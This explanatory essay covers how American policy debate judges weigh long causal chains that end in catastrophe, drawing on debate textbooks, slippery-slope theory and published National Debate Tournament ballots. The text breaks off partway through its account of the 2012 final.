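# How judges weigh long chains of argument that end in catastrophe

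## How an American policy debate is argued and judged

Policy debate is a contest for American high school and college students. One team of two defends a government plan, another team of two attacks it, and a judge picks the winner. Much of the attack consists of predictions about the plan's consequences, which can be remote. For example, a team might argue that a change to the farm bill would lose the president votes for a trade deal, that the deal's failure would sour relations with a rival power, and that the quarrel would end in nuclear war. Such an argument is a chain in which each event supposedly causes the next. Debaters routinely make these arguments, and judges sometimes base their decisions on them.

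The rules and customs of policy debate help explain why a sensible judge might vote for a long chain of argument that ends in catastrophe, even though every added step makes the ending less likely. Such votes may also matter to people outside debate, many of whom have to weigh similar arguments. Some AI researchers propose a method of oversight called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a weaker judge.

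### The contest

Debaters spend an academic year on one broad topic, called the resolution, and argue both sides of it at each tournament. The affirmative team chooses a specific plan that fits the resolution. Snider (2008), in the beginners' textbook *The Code of the Debater*, gives the example of a resolution on American policy towards Mexico, for which the affirmative might choose a plan about immigration, trade or drugs. The affirmative must show that a serious problem exists, that present policy won't solve it, and that the plan will. If it fails, the negative team wins by default.

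Under a convention called fiat, both teams assume that the plan would be adopted and argue about whether it should be, so nobody has to show that Congress would pass it. Because the plan's passage is the first event in the negative's chain of argument, only the later steps are open to doubt.

The negative team can argue that the problem is small, that the plan won't work, or that the plan falls outside the resolution. It can offer a counterplan, or rival proposal, such as job training when the affirmative wants longer prison terms. It can present a kritik, which attacks the assumptions or language behind the plan, for example by questioning whether tests measure learning when the plan aims to raise test scores. It can also present a disadvantage, an argument that the plan would cause a harm that would not otherwise happen. Long chains of argument usually appear in disadvantages.

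The speeches follow a fixed order. The college times below come from the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026), and the high school times from the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025). Three minutes of cross-examination follow each constructive speech.

| Speech | College (minutes) | High school (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 9 | 8 |
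| First negative constructive | 9 | 8 |
| Second affirmative constructive | 9 | 8 |
| Second negative constructive | 9 | 8 |
| First negative rebuttal | 6 | 5 |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 6 | 5 |
| Second negative rebuttal | 6 | 5 |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 6 | 5 |
| Preparation time, per team | 10 | 8 |

Teams introduce their arguments in the constructives. In the rebuttals they may read new evidence but may not start a new disadvantage. Midway through the debate, the negative gives two speeches back to back. In college these total fifteen minutes, and the next affirmative speaker has six minutes to answer them. Speaking quickly and making many short arguments both help. In *Debate 101*, another beginners' guide, Smelko and Smelko (2013) remark that debaters at the top national level have become "more argument making machines than persuasive persuaders".

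Judges also work under time pressure. A college debate has 72 minutes of talk and up to 20 minutes of preparation. In a preliminary round of the National Debate Tournament, the judge must hand in a decision within two hours and 45 minutes of the official start, which leaves at most 73 minutes to decide if both teams use all their time. If the judge misses the deadline, a coin toss decides that judge's vote.

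Most evidence takes the form of cards, which are quoted passages from published sources that debaters read aloud. College rules require a full citation for each card, and a judge who finds that a team has distorted or faked one must give that team the loss and the guilty speaker zero points. The rules don't penalize a team for accurately quoting a bad prediction, so it is up to the other team to challenge it.

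By custom, judges treat a dropped argument, one the opposing team failed to answer, as true. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a set of instructions for tournament judges, tells them to "treat it as valid even if you personally disagree with it". This is meant to be fair, since students choose neither their topic nor their side, and a judge who supplied the missing answer would be debating for one of the teams. Training slides from the NFHS, the national federation of high school associations, also warn judges not to do the debaters' work for them.

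The custom of treating a dropped, or unanswered, argument as conceded helps long chains, because an implausible link can count at full strength if the opposing debater runs out of time to answer it. Some judges resist this custom. One writes in a tournament's published *Judge Philosophies* that a dropped argument does not oblige a judge to vote for it, and that the team must still explain why it matters. The essay *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* goes further and attacks judges who reason, "I'm not sure what this argument means but it's dropped". It argues that refusing to check whether an argument is complete is also a form of intervention and rewards sloppy debating.

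### The parts of a disadvantage

A full disadvantage has up to four parts. Snider's example is a plan for costly preventive repair of bridges, and with one gap filled in it runs like this:

- Uniqueness: the harm is not happening already. Welfare and food stamps are safe for now.
- Link: the plan triggers something. The repairs cost an enormous amount of money.
- Internal links: the trigger leads on to the harm. The money has to come out of other programmes, and politicians cut the ones with the weakest backers, which are the programmes for the poor.
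- Impact: the harm itself. More people suffer, and more children go hungry.

Debaters reserve the plain word "link" for the first causal step, though the later steps are links in the ordinary sense as well.

Uniqueness, the requirement that the plan make a difference to the harm, is easy to overlook. Snider explains it with a cliff. A shove makes no difference to someone already running towards the edge, while someone standing at the edge needs only a nudge and someone well back needs a hard push. So for a harm that happens all at once or not at all, such as nuclear war, the negative has to argue that the world is safe without the plan but close enough to disaster that the plan would cause it. A harm that grows by degrees, such as exposure to radiation, is easier to argue, because the negative can admit that some of it is already happening and argue only that the plan adds more.

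This structure doesn't limit how bad the impact may be, and beginners learn early to expect catastrophic ones. Smelko and Smelko give ready-made answers for a debater who meets a disadvantage "about which you know NOTHING". One answer has a blank for the impact, with nuclear war, economic collapse and terrorism as the suggested fillings.

### Offence, defence and the weighing of impacts

Debaters sort their replies into offence, which gives the judge a reason to vote for their side, and defence, which only weakens the other side's reasons. In the bridge debate, an affirmative speaker who points out that bonds could pay for the repairs is playing defence, because the reply reduces or removes the disadvantage but adds no benefit to the plan. A speaker who argues that sound bridges bring jobs and tax revenue, so that welfare is safer with the plan, is playing offence. Debaters call this kind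 of offence a turn, because it turns the other team's argument into a reason to vote against them.

A team can also turn the impact by arguing that the supposed harm would be good. Doing both at once is a well-known way to lose, because a team that argues that its plan prevents the cuts and that the cuts would be good has argued against its own plan.

The distinction between offence and defence matters for chains of argument because defence seldom reduces a claim to nothing. Snider compares the decision to a pair of scales and warns debaters that it is difficult to win only by taking weight off the other team's side. If a judge accepts most of the defence against a disadvantage but still sees a small risk, and the affirmative has no offence left anywhere in the debate, the negative wins on that risk. Debaters call this "a risk of offense", and the same reasoning can help the affirmative.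 *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* criticises judges who use the phrase to vote for a plan when they cannot explain how it would work.

Usually both sides have shown some impact, so the judge has to compare them. In another set of *Judge Philosophies*, one judge asks debaters to make this comparison in their rebuttals by probability, magnitude and time frame. Snider adds whether the damage could be reversed. Sooner impacts usually count for more, partly because people know more about the near future and partly because a plan's benefits may arrive before its harms. Extinction outweighs other impacts on magnitude and can't be reversed, so the other team has to contest its probability and timing. Smelko and Smelko's stock answers do this by weighing the plan's certain benefits against a mere risk, and people suffering today against a war that can't begin until several internal links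 have occurred.

How does a judge put these together? Snider offers an equation and works it through with a plan for brighter rear lights on cars. Rear-end collisions kill 10,000 people a year. Existing measures fail to prevent 80% of those deaths, and the lights would prevent half of the remainder:

10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4,000 lives saved.

The negative answers that drivers who feel safer drive more recklessly, which would cause 5,000 extra deaths. Since 5,000 is more than 4,000, the negative wins.

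The example discounts the affirmative's figure twice but doesn't discount the negative's. This does not affect the result there, because the negative has proved its point. But if the recklessness theory were only 50% likely to be true, the expected toll would fall to 2,500 and the affirmative would win. The negative needs to be more than 80% sure of its theory to win. Elsewhere in the book, Snider complains that debaters too often treat a scenario as either 100% or 0% likely, when the truth lies somewhere in between.

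Two rules apply to every comparison of this kind:

1. A chain cannot be more probable than its least probable link.
2. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

A chain of argument is usually weaker than its weakest link, which only sets an upper limit on the chain's strength. The proverb Snider teaches, that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, therefore overstates how strong most chains are.

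The rules can favor opposite decisions. A long chain of argument may make the catastrophe very unlikely, but the judge multiplies that small probability by the size of the impact. If the impact were eight billion deaths instead of 5,000 road deaths, a chance of one in two million would be enough to match the 4,000 lives that the lights would save. This is a large part of why a sensible person can vote for a story they do not believe. The debate theorist David Berube attacked this habit as "mini-max reasoning".

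### Who judges, and who picks the judges

Most judges at serious tournaments are coaches and former debaters. At the National Debate Tournament, a judge must have a bachelor's degree or no longer be eligible to compete there, and must have judged at least nine rounds on the current topic. Judges must also publish a judging philosophy and declare any conflicts of interest. Each school must supply thirteen rounds of judging for every team it enters, so most judges come with the teams. These rules require experience in debate but no knowledge of nuclear strategy or trade policy.

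High school judging is more mixed, and in some leagues parents do much of it. Snider divides judges into regulars who know the procedures, educators who care more about teaching than about the contest, and people who were handed a ballot and told to judge. For the last group he advises slower speech, no jargon, and arguments that stay close to conventional wisdom. A debater who follows that advice would present a chain of argument from a farm bill to war only to the regulars.

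Debaters can often find out in advance what sort of judge they have. The Texas school league, UIL, publishes profiles in which judges rate from 1 to 5 how essential disadvantages are and how acceptable kritiks are. The profiles also give codes for each judge's experience as a debater or coach.

At many tournaments, teams also help to choose the judge. Under mutual preference, every team ranks the judges before the tournament, and the organisers look for one whom both teams in a round have ranked about equally. FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging* describes a Florida high school league's simple version. Each team must grade at least half the judges A, may grade up to 20% of them C, and may strike up to 10%. The system puts equal grades ahead of high ones, so it will choose a judge whom both teams graded C over one whom one team graded A and the other B. The National Debate Tournament also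 requires some form of mutual preference. For its elimination rounds, at least the twenty judges at the bottom of each team's list count as strikes.

Letting teams rank and strike judges favours judges who accept the customs. If a judge writes in her published philosophy that she gives no weight to five-step routes to nuclear war, every team that relies on such routes will rank her near the bottom, and one team's strike is enough to keep her from judging a debate. Those teams have no such reason to avoid a judge who will vote on any argument the other side left unanswered.

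The best account of the effect is anecdotal and comes from Lincoln-Douglas debate, a neighbouring format in which one student debates another. In *Mutual Judge Preference is a Good Thing* (Rostrum, 2013), the coach Jim Menick recalls, without giving counts, that at first only the teams on the national circuit bothered to rank judges. Those teams got the judges they preferred, while everyone else got the circuit's favourites or judges drawn at random. He thinks the circuit style of debating was almost guaranteed to succeed.

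Menick still defends the system, provided that every team ranks the judges. As more traditional teams began to do so, he saw more debates between teams with different tastes go to a judge neither would have picked first, which forces both to adapt. But if both teams have built their season on long chains, they will agree on a judge who hears such chains every weekend. At the high school nationals, a computer assigns the two judges for each preliminary round, so a team that has prepared an argument ending in nuclear war may have to present it to a judge it would never have chosen.

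## How debaters build a chain to extinction, and how to test its links

Berube's essay *Debunking Mini-Max Reasoning* (2000) takes apart a disadvantage that college teams used while Bill Clinton was president. In outline, it had four links:

1. The plan diverts President Clinton's attention from the Middle East.
2. Without his attention, a peace deal between Israel and Syria fails.
3. Fighting follows and escalates.
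4. The escalation ends in a nuclear war, which ends life on Earth.

Berube considers this typical mini-max reasoning, in which a huge harm makes up for a tiny probability. Part of its appeal comes from the writer Jonathan Schell's claim that extinction is an infinite stake.

None of the links is silly on its own. Presidents have limited time, and Clinton was trying to broker a deal between Israel and Syria. But the first link would apply to nearly any plan, since anything a president works on takes time from something else. And between the third link and the fourth, fighters have to attack, a government has to answer with something worse, outside powers have to join in, and somebody has to use a nuclear weapon and provoke a nuclear response.

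The talks collapsed in March 2000, although Clinton had given them a lot of time and had met Syria's president in Geneva. Israel fought a war with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah in 2006. No nuclear war followed either event. One outcome can't show how likely nuclear war was, but it does show that the debaters had assumed the deal lacked only a president's attention and that nobody would stop the escalation.

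### Joining the cards

A debater can link a farm bill to nuclear war by searching for "farm bill" near "political capital", then for "political capital" near "trade deal", and so on until she finds a passage that mentions nuclear war. Each search yields a card, and a shared word or phrase joins each card to the next. Berube complains that keyword searching made this easy. Every link in the finished chain has a published source, but none of those authors claimed that the farm bill would lead to nuclear war.

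Harrison describes a similar chain that includes a recession in a post on the site Ethos Debate, and thinks the original authors would laugh to hear how debaters use their work.

Searching has since become even easier. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) describes a search engine covering 187,386 pieces of evidence that debaters compiled over seven years, and reports that members of the national high school association use it extensively. A card found this way is a passage that another debater has already cut and summarised. Checking what the original author was writing about takes extra effort.

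A word can also change meaning from one card to the next. Suppose a trade lawyer warns that a new tariff will bring "conflict" with China, meaning retaliation and lawsuits. A defence analyst writes that a "conflict" with China could go nuclear, meaning that ships are already firing at each other. A debater can quote both accurately, but neither card shows that a trade dispute would lead to fighting. "Collapse", "instability" and "crisis" can shift in the same way. The rules against distorting evidence don't help here, because the debater hasn't distorted either card.

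Some links rest on a rhetorical flourish. A columnist who ends an article by warning that the whole region will go up in flames probably wants to be remembered, and may not have thought about how likely that is or how it would happen. When a debater reads that sentence as a card, it sounds like an expert's forecast. A judge can ask whether the author gave reasons for the prediction elsewhere in the article, or would have bet money on it.

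This makes it hard for the other team to respond. *flowsheet logic and notecard logic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that a debater could not even call water wet without a card. Experts seldom publish refutations of claims that nobody has made, so the opposing team is unlikely to find a card denying that the farm bill leads to nuclear war. It has to point out the gap between two cards and rely on the judge to accept an argument without a card.

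It is hard to say how common these chains are. Harrison thinks that nuclear war comes up with "absurd frequency" but gives no count. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) provides public material for one. It contains over 3.5 million documents from high school and college debate, and a second version includes 25 fields about the quality of the arguments, added by a language model. Searching these for "extinction" would give only a rough count, because the word also appears in cards that deny the risk, and a popular card can appear many times. A better count would record the final impact that each team claimed in an actual debate and whether the judge voted on it. It would also show how common AI catastrophe has become as an ending, compared with nuclear war.

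### Questions for each link

Berube divides his tests into three groups: probability and source, scenario construction, and perceptual bias. These groups make a good checklist for a judge, though some of the questions under them come from other writers.

On probability and source, a judge can ask:

- Who says that this event would lead to the next one, and do they know the subject?
- Do they say that it is likely, or only that it could happen?
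- If all the earlier events had already happened, how likely would this one be?
- How often has the first event happened without the second?

The judge has to answer the third question for every link, because the probability of the chain is the product of the answers. The question is easy to get wrong. An expert on Israel and Syria may think a nuclear exchange very unlikely in general but much more likely after a chemical attack, and the judge needs the second estimate.

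The last question is a milder form of Harrison's argument that decades of policymaking without a nuclear war refute these disadvantages outright. Harrison's version goes too far, since a small risk is compatible with decades without a war. Appealing to the past works better on single links. Trade deals have failed before and presidents have often been distracted, so a judge can ask what usually happened next.

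Liga and Palmirani (2020), in *Uncertainty in Argumentation Schemes*, suggest asking what indicates that an event may happen and whether those indications are strong enough, because predictions about the distant future can't be settled in advance. A debater can reasonably demand some sign that a war would follow, but not proof.

On the construction of the scenario:

- Does each card begin where the one before it ended, with the key words meaning the same thing?
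- Who has to act at this step, and what else could they do?
- Does the author assume that everyone else stands still?
- Could the plan also make the catastrophe less likely?

Harrison illustrates the second and third of these with a short chain in which relations between America and China worsen, China grows desperate, and a miscalculation leads to nuclear war. The cards describe every insult and military standoff as if nothing else were going on. But diplomats can also see the danger, and much of their job is to prevent it.

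Debaters often forget to ask whether the plan could also make the catastrophe less likely. A post on Ethos Debate describes a debate about a plan to deal with jellyfish, in which the negative argued that the plan would lead to nuclear war. The affirmative replied that this was highly unlikely. It never pointed out that its plan might relieve mass starvation, a harm the negative hadn't contested, and so make a desperate country less likely to start a war. Nor did it argue that working with China on jellyfish might improve relations. These replies are as speculative as the disadvantage, but they can still answer it, because if a judge can't tell whether the plan raises or lowers the chance of war, that chance gives no reason to vote either way.

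Perceptual bias is harder to test for, since the judge is the one who may have it. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and a vivid ending may make this worse. A judge can check for the bias by imagining a milder ending. If Berube's chain stopped after the second link, with the deal dead and Israel and Syria back in their usual stalemate, would a distracted president still seem likely to have killed the deal? That link's probability doesn't depend on what comes after it, so if the judge's estimate drops without the nuclear war, fear of the war had inflated it.

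### Walton and the slippery slope

Outside debate, people often dismiss arguments like these as slippery slopes. The philosopher Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, thinks some slippery slopes are reasonable, and his main example is a father's advice to a daughter who has been offered heroin at a party. At first she could stop whenever she liked. The pleasure leads her to repeat it, her body adapts, and withdrawal makes it increasingly hard to give up. Eventually she can no longer stop, though nobody can identify that point beforehand, and she loses her health, career or life.

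Walton draws six premises from cases like this:

1. Someone is considering a first action.
2. That action would lead to a second, and so on through a sequence.
3. Part of the sequence is a grey zone without clear borders.
4. The person can still stop until some point in the grey zone.
5. After that point the person has to carry on.
6. The end is a catastrophe.

He calls whatever pushes the sequence along a driver. In the heroin case the first driver is pleasure and the second is withdrawal.

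Walton says one of the most important critical questions to ask about such an argument is whether someone can draw a bright line through the grey zone. Courts and legislatures do this all the time by making a rule and refining it as new cases come up. He thinks an opponent can use this reply without yet knowing where the line will fall. For Berube's chain, the question is whether the leaders involved would know they were about to pass the point of no return. The first use of a nuclear weapon is a very bright line. Leaders might still cross it, but they could hardly do so without noticing.

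Many slippery slope arguments leave out the intermediate steps. When Britain decided in 2015 to allow babies with genetic material from three people, opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure doesn't automatically mean approving others. Walton thinks this reply is good enough until the opponents fill in the missing steps. Debaters, by contrast, fill in every step and have a card for each one, so their chains look far better supported than the designer-baby warning, even when the cards don't fit together.

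Berube's chain doesn't quite match Walton's six premises. In the heroin example, one person takes the drug repeatedly, but Berube's chain includes an American plan, a failed negotiation and a war, which involve different people making different decisions. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects that Walton's account can't distinguish slippery slopes from other arguments about consequences. A judge doesn't have to settle that dispute, because Walton counts every slippery slope as an argument from bad consequences. He and his co-authors have three general questions for such arguments, which Liga and Palmirani quote: how likely are the consequences, what evidence is there for them and is it enough, and are there opposite consequences to consider?

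Calling an argument a slippery slope doesn't refute it. In a review of an earlier book by Walton, van der Burg reports Walton's view that such arguments vary in strength and are rarely outright fallacies.

### Volokh on how real slopes work

The law professor Eugene Volokh has a broader definition, which suits debate better. For Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a slippery slope is any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about one you oppose. He asks how, exactly, the first decision would have that effect. Take the claim that registering guns would lead to confiscating them. Volokh finds six ways it might happen:

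- People come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants.
- Registration seems too small to bother opposing, and so do the next few small measures, until together they amount to something close to confiscation.
- Winning on registration gives gun control campaigners political momentum.
- The nuisance of registering puts people off buying guns, so fewer voters own one and care about keeping it.
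- The government now knows which homes to search, which makes confiscation cheaper.
- The register gives police legal grounds for searches that the Constitution would otherwise forbid.

Volokh finds only the last two of the six mechanisms fairly plausible. All six start with registration and end with confiscation, so a debater who merely asserts that one leads to the other hasn't yet made a claim that can be checked. Each mechanism needs its own evidence. The fourth depends on whether registration reduces gun ownership, and the fifth on whether the cost of searching every home is what now prevents confiscation.

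Volokh also warns against relying on the fact that two policies are easy to tell apart, because other voters, judges and legislators may not draw the line there. He illustrates this with two newspaper reports from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 an official of the regional health commission said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission was worried about minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The official's assurance didn't hold, but that doesn't show that the first measure caused the second, since attitudes to smoking could have changed without it. Volokh admits that such questions are hard to research.

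Believing in too many slippery slopes also does harm. Some people will vote against a measure they think is good because they fear where it might lead, and the measure may fail. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. A judge who accepts every disadvantage that ends in war will likewise reject good plans.

### When a long chain deserves more credit

Long chains are usually weak because every step gives somebody a chance to stop. Berube makes an exception for some, such as those where the people who could interrupt the chain share motives and blind spots. For example, two governments may both believe that backing down invites attack, and each may be sure the other is bluffing. If one ignores a chance to calm things down, the other probably will too, for the same reason. Counting them as two separate safeguards would make the chain look weaker than it is.

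Walton's heroin case is an extreme example. Stopping depends on the same person at every step, and the drug makes her less able to stop each time. Walton notes that even in this case medical help might break the sequence, so it matters whether anyone outside the sequence is free of the motive driving it.

Political campaigns can work in a similar way. Volokh points out that a movement rarely disbands after it wins. Its staff have experience, volunteers, donors and jobs they want to keep, so they will probably find a new proposal to push. The first victory therefore helps supply people to work for the next one.

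A team that relies on Berube's exception still needs evidence for it. In the Clinton example, the leaders of Israel, Syria and the United States had different aims, but all of them had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war. The team would have to show what all of them were likely to miss, and a card saying that each was hostile wouldn't be enough.

### The case for letting debaters argue this way

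Even the critics think policy debate teaches something. Harrison lists research, decision making and deep analysis, but gives most of the credit to the homeschool leagues and accuses public school debaters of neglecting the merits of plans in favour of stock disasters. The LessWrong writer remembers friends who were brilliant at keeping many arguments in their heads and finding the right card for each, but after watching some of them for a decade, sometimes suspects that debate damaged their reasoning. Neither writer compares debaters with similar students who never debated, so neither can tell what effect debate had.

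There is also a good argument for building these chains. Policies do have remote side effects, and someone has to think about them. A student who wants to connect a farm bill to a war has to read about Congress, trade and nuclear deterrence, which she might never have done otherwise, and her opponent has to work out which link fails. Volokh makes a similar point about slippery slopes, that understanding how they work helps one side build its argument and the other side rebut it.

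This only works if finding the broken link wins debates. When a judge votes on any remaining risk, a student who spots the broken link learns that finding it hardly mattered.

*Living on a Slippery Slope* accepts that some slippery slope arguments are sound but advises people to avoid them in moral and political debate, because they mainly serve to make people afraid of change. Harrison wants judges to treat ridiculous chains as having basically zero probability, but it is hard to know which chains are ridiculous before the other team has answered them. Volokh complains in *Slippery Slope June*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that people both make and reject slippery slope arguments too categorically.

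Harrison's long-term remedy is to bring in more judges from the wider community. In the meantime, Harrison advises debaters to beat these arguments in the debate itself, starting with the reply the affirmative forgot to make in the jellyfish debate.

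## What judges wrote when they decided such debates

The judges of the National Debate Tournament's final round often publish their reasons afterwards. These written ballots, which can run to many pages, show how experienced judges decide whether to base their vote on a chain of argument that ends in catastrophe. The ballots from five finals cover most of the ways they do this.

| Final | Main chain to catastrophe | Argued by | Result |
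|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Better relations with Europe bring a two-state settlement, which leaves Israel exposed and leads to nuclear war | Kansas | Kansas won 4–1 |
| 2012 | Police training in Tunisia attracts investors, which makes a new gas pipeline unnecessary and averts a war with Russia | Northwestern | Georgetown won 3–2 |
| 2015 | State courts that enforce human rights treaties end up weakening NATO, and Russia turns aggressive | Michigan | Northwestern won 3–2 |
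| 2019 | A curb on the first use of nuclear weapons weakens the president, who then fails to contain a bioweapon | Kentucky | Kentucky won |
| 2023 | Artificial intelligence helps to cause an accidental nuclear war | Michigan | Wake Forest won 4–1 |

In the table, the team with the chain won twice and lost three times, so a chain that ends in extinction doesn't guarantee a win at this level. But the judges hardly discuss how many steps a chain has, and none of them multiplies the probabilities of the steps. They ask which arguments the other team answered, how much of each risk remained after those answers, and which team's catastrophe was worse.

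### Arguments that nobody answered

In 2009 the topic was farm subsidies, and Kansas proposed to end subsidies for grain. Wake Forest offered a counterplan, connected with the death penalty, that would do the same thing on certain conditions and improve relations with Germany and the European Union along the way. Kansas replied that better relations with Europe would be a disaster:

1. America and Europe, working together, would bring about a two-state settlement between Israel and the Palestinians.
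2. Israel would give up territory that it needs for its defence.
3. It would rely more on its nuclear weapons, and its enemies would grow bolder.
4. The result would be a nuclear war.

The chain of argument that decided a debate about farming began with the counterplan and had nothing to do with farms. Four of the five judges explained their votes in the National Debate Tournament's *Judges Ballots 2009* (2009), and all four voted for Kansas.

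The last steps of Kansas's argument came from Beres, a professor of political science. Wake Forest called him a hack and asked the judges to reduce the risk by 5%. One judge, Will Repko, agreed that Beres was "certainly extreme" but was reluctant to reduce the risk by more than Wake Forest had requested. If Wake Forest had asked him to halve it, he would at least have had to consider doing so. Another judge, Eric Morris, thought Kansas would win even after the 5% cut.

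Wake Forest also said that its counterplan would prevent a war involving Germany, and Kansas barely answered. David Heidt wrote that the claim "makes very little sense", but he gave Wake Forest the point because "sometimes judging requires a suspension of disbelief when dealing with dropped arguments". The point didn't help Wake Forest much, because Heidt found the card weak and saw nothing in it to suggest a nuclear war. Morris decided that Kansas had never conceded any particular war.

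Their caution is a good model. The custom requires a judge to accept what a dropped argument claimed, but the judge must still decide how much it claimed. A team that fails to answer "better relations with Germany prevent war" hasn't agreed that a war is coming, or that it would be large.

The custom can also lead judges to give weight to claims that are plainly false. Wake Forest had read a card predicting that the Senate would vote on Christopher Hill, President Obama's nominee for ambassador to Iraq, on a date that had already passed. Kansas accepted the card, which implied that Hill now had the job. Heidt thought this "HIGHLY unlikely", but gave it some credence because both teams had agreed to it. The Senate still hadn't confirmed Hill when Morris wrote his ballot, as anyone in the room could have quickly checked.

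### Objections that judges keep to themselves

Kansas claimed that its plan would remove the root cause of terrorism. This mattered because Wake Forest's best remaining argument was that its counterplan would get Europe's help against bioterrorism, which could cause extinction. If the plan ended terrorism, that help would be unnecessary.

Heidt didn't believe the Kansas position, which he summed up as "everyone likes us after the plan and I guess the jihad is over". He thought that a single group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, could end the world even if nearly every other terrorist gave up. But Wake Forest had not challenged Kansas's claim in time, so he let it stand. He wrote that a better explanation from Wake Forest might have changed his vote.

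This rewards exaggeration, because a team that claims to end terrorism, rather than reduce it by 2%, leaves no room for the other side's counterplan if nobody challenges the claim.

The 2019 final offers an even clearer case. Georgia's plan had Congress write into law some treaty protocols that limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Kentucky argued that this would end in extinction:

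1. Having won a fight over nuclear weapons, Congress would take away more of the president's war powers.
2. The president could no longer act quickly in an emergency.
3. After an attack with an engineered disease, the military would impose a quarantine too late.
4. The disease would kill everyone.

Kentucky's counterplan avoided the first step by having Congress authorise the president to adopt the same limits himself. In the National Debate Tournament's *2019 Final Round Ballots* (2019), judges Matt Gomez and Brovero voted for Kentucky, and judge Crunkilton voted for Georgia.

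One of Georgia's sources had written that no lawmaker would insist on deliberating while terrorists were setting off weapons of mass destruction. Brovero called that sentence "incredibly rhetorically powerful" and said it would have eased the worry that a stronger Congress would slow the response to a plague. But Brovero didn't count it, because Georgia hadn't highlighted it. Debaters highlight the words of a card that they intend to read aloud, and many judges ignore the rest.

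Highlighting can also leave a card making little sense. Crunkilton, who voted for Georgia, copied out the highlighted part of Kentucky's main card on presidential power and wrote that it "seems like a bunch of random words". He also asked why Congress couldn't simply tell the military to deal with the attack. Kentucky had said that the president offered speed and secrecy, but hadn't explained why secrecy would help against a disease or why Congress would be slow.

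Crunkilton considered whether he was doing Georgia's work for it, and decided that he would be interfering more if he refused to connect Georgia's arguments about Congress with the bioweapon. Brovero and Gomez differed from him on what counted as intervention. All three took the rule against intervention seriously, but it didn't determine how they should decide.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Georgia had argued late in the debate that Congress makes better decisions about war than the president, and Kentucky's last speech mostly objected that the argument was new. Crunkilton allowed the argument, Brovero allowed parts of it, and Gomez allowed it but applied it mostly to foreign policy, not disease. All three judges spent much effort on whether Georgia could make the argument, a separate question from whether Congress would do better.

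Some judges put substance before technique. In 2009 Repko had to decide whether Kansas had answered the argument about a German war by pointing, rather vaguely, to a card it had read earlier, and he let the answer count. He wrote that a judge sets a kind of curriculum, because debaters will adapt to whatever wins, and that he didn't want to teach them that precise labelling matters more than whether one argument answers another. Anyone designing a process for judging arguments faces the same choice. If judges may not use an objection they can see for themselves, advocates will learn to win by overloading each other with arguments.

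### When a tiny risk is enough

The 2015 final shows how much can depend on whether a judge is willing to call a small risk zero. Northwestern argued that state courts should legalise prostitution because human rights treaties require it and, more generally, that active state courts would help America keep its treaty commitments and so gain influence abroad. Michigan's counterplan was for Congress to legalise prostitution instead. Michigan argued that Northwestern's plan would encourage state courts to interpret international law, and that the courts would eventually interfere with military matters, allies would lose confidence in American commitments, and Russia would exploit a weakened NATO.

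All five ballots appear in the National Debate Tournament's *Judges Ballots 2015* (2015). The tournament's 2019 file also contains James Herndon's ballot, apparently by mistake. Herndon voted for Michigan although he saw only an "incredibly small but present risk" that the chain would happen. He wrote of the step from human rights to military law, "academically I'm not comfortable saying I believe that to be true", but he voted for Michigan because it had shown some risk of that step.

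The counterplan helps explain Herndon's vote. Herndon thought that Congress could achieve nearly everything the state courts could, which left almost no added benefit to weigh against the risk. He admitted that the impact was large but "probably didn't need to be". Suppose a plan would save 4,000 lives and a counterplan would save 3,990. A disadvantage that applies only to the plan then has to outweigh ten lives instead of 4,000. This is why teams with a far-fetched disadvantage often pair it with a counterplan.

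Paul Johnson, the other judge who voted for Michigan, thought that Northwestern had undermined its own defense. To show that its plan would do a lot of good, Northwestern had argued that state courts would become much more active, which was the first link in Michigan's chain. It is hard for a team to claim both that its plan will have large benefits and that it will have no side effects.

The three judges in the majority examined the link more sceptically. One of them, under the heading "Why the risk of the disad is low", wrote that state courts had seldom reached conflicting interpretations of international law, and that nearly all the evidence in the debate suggested they would keep deferring to the federal government on national security. Michigan had warned that America must speak with one voice, but that warning matters much less if state courts defer whenever soldiers are involved.

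After rereading Michigan's key card many times, Seth Gannon concluded that its author was worried about states that resist federal agreements because those agreements intrude on state powers. Northwestern's plan did almost the opposite by bringing the states into line with treaties the federal government had already signed, so Gannon found no link at all. He identified this gap between two cards, which an earlier section described, by asking what situation the author had in mind.

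John Turner could not explain how the plan would lead to NATO's choices about Russia. He also accepted Northwestern's argument that a low risk should count as no risk "or bad decisions result". He and Gannon both saw a small advantage for the plan over the counterplan, and with the risk discounted, that was enough for the plan to win.

Any judge can use Turner's test by trying to tell the story from the first event to the last in their own words, with a reason for each step. That requires understanding how the catastrophe would happen. Herndon set an easier standard for the debater by asking whether the team had won some risk, which a team can do with a card that the other side answers badly.

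Few judges are as willing as Turner to round a risk down. "I am not a zero-risk kind of guy", Repko wrote in his 2009 National Debate Tournament ballot. He accepted most of what Kansas said about terrorism, but wrote that it would probably not have won the debate by itself. If Kansas had not also argued that the counterplan would cause a nuclear war, he would have asked why anyone would turn down a little extra protection against bioterrorism, and there would have been no answer. Kansas had good defence, but it was saved by its offence, the chain of argument leading from the counterplan to nuclear war.

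This teaches debaters to answer one catastrophe with another. Having some disaster to weigh against the opponent's may matter more than whether better relations with Europe are likely to lead to nuclear war.

### Catastrophes on both sides

The winners of the 2012 final attacked chains as such, and still won partly on a claim about extinction. Northwestern's plan was for the American Justice Department to offer police training to Tunisia. William Mosley-Jensen set out its main chain in the National Debate Tournament's *Judges Ballots 2012* (2012):

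1. Trained police are less corrupt, so business in Tunisia no longer has to pay what amounts to a corruption tax.
2. Foreign investors regain confidence and put money into Tunisian energy.
3. More North African energy reaches Europe.
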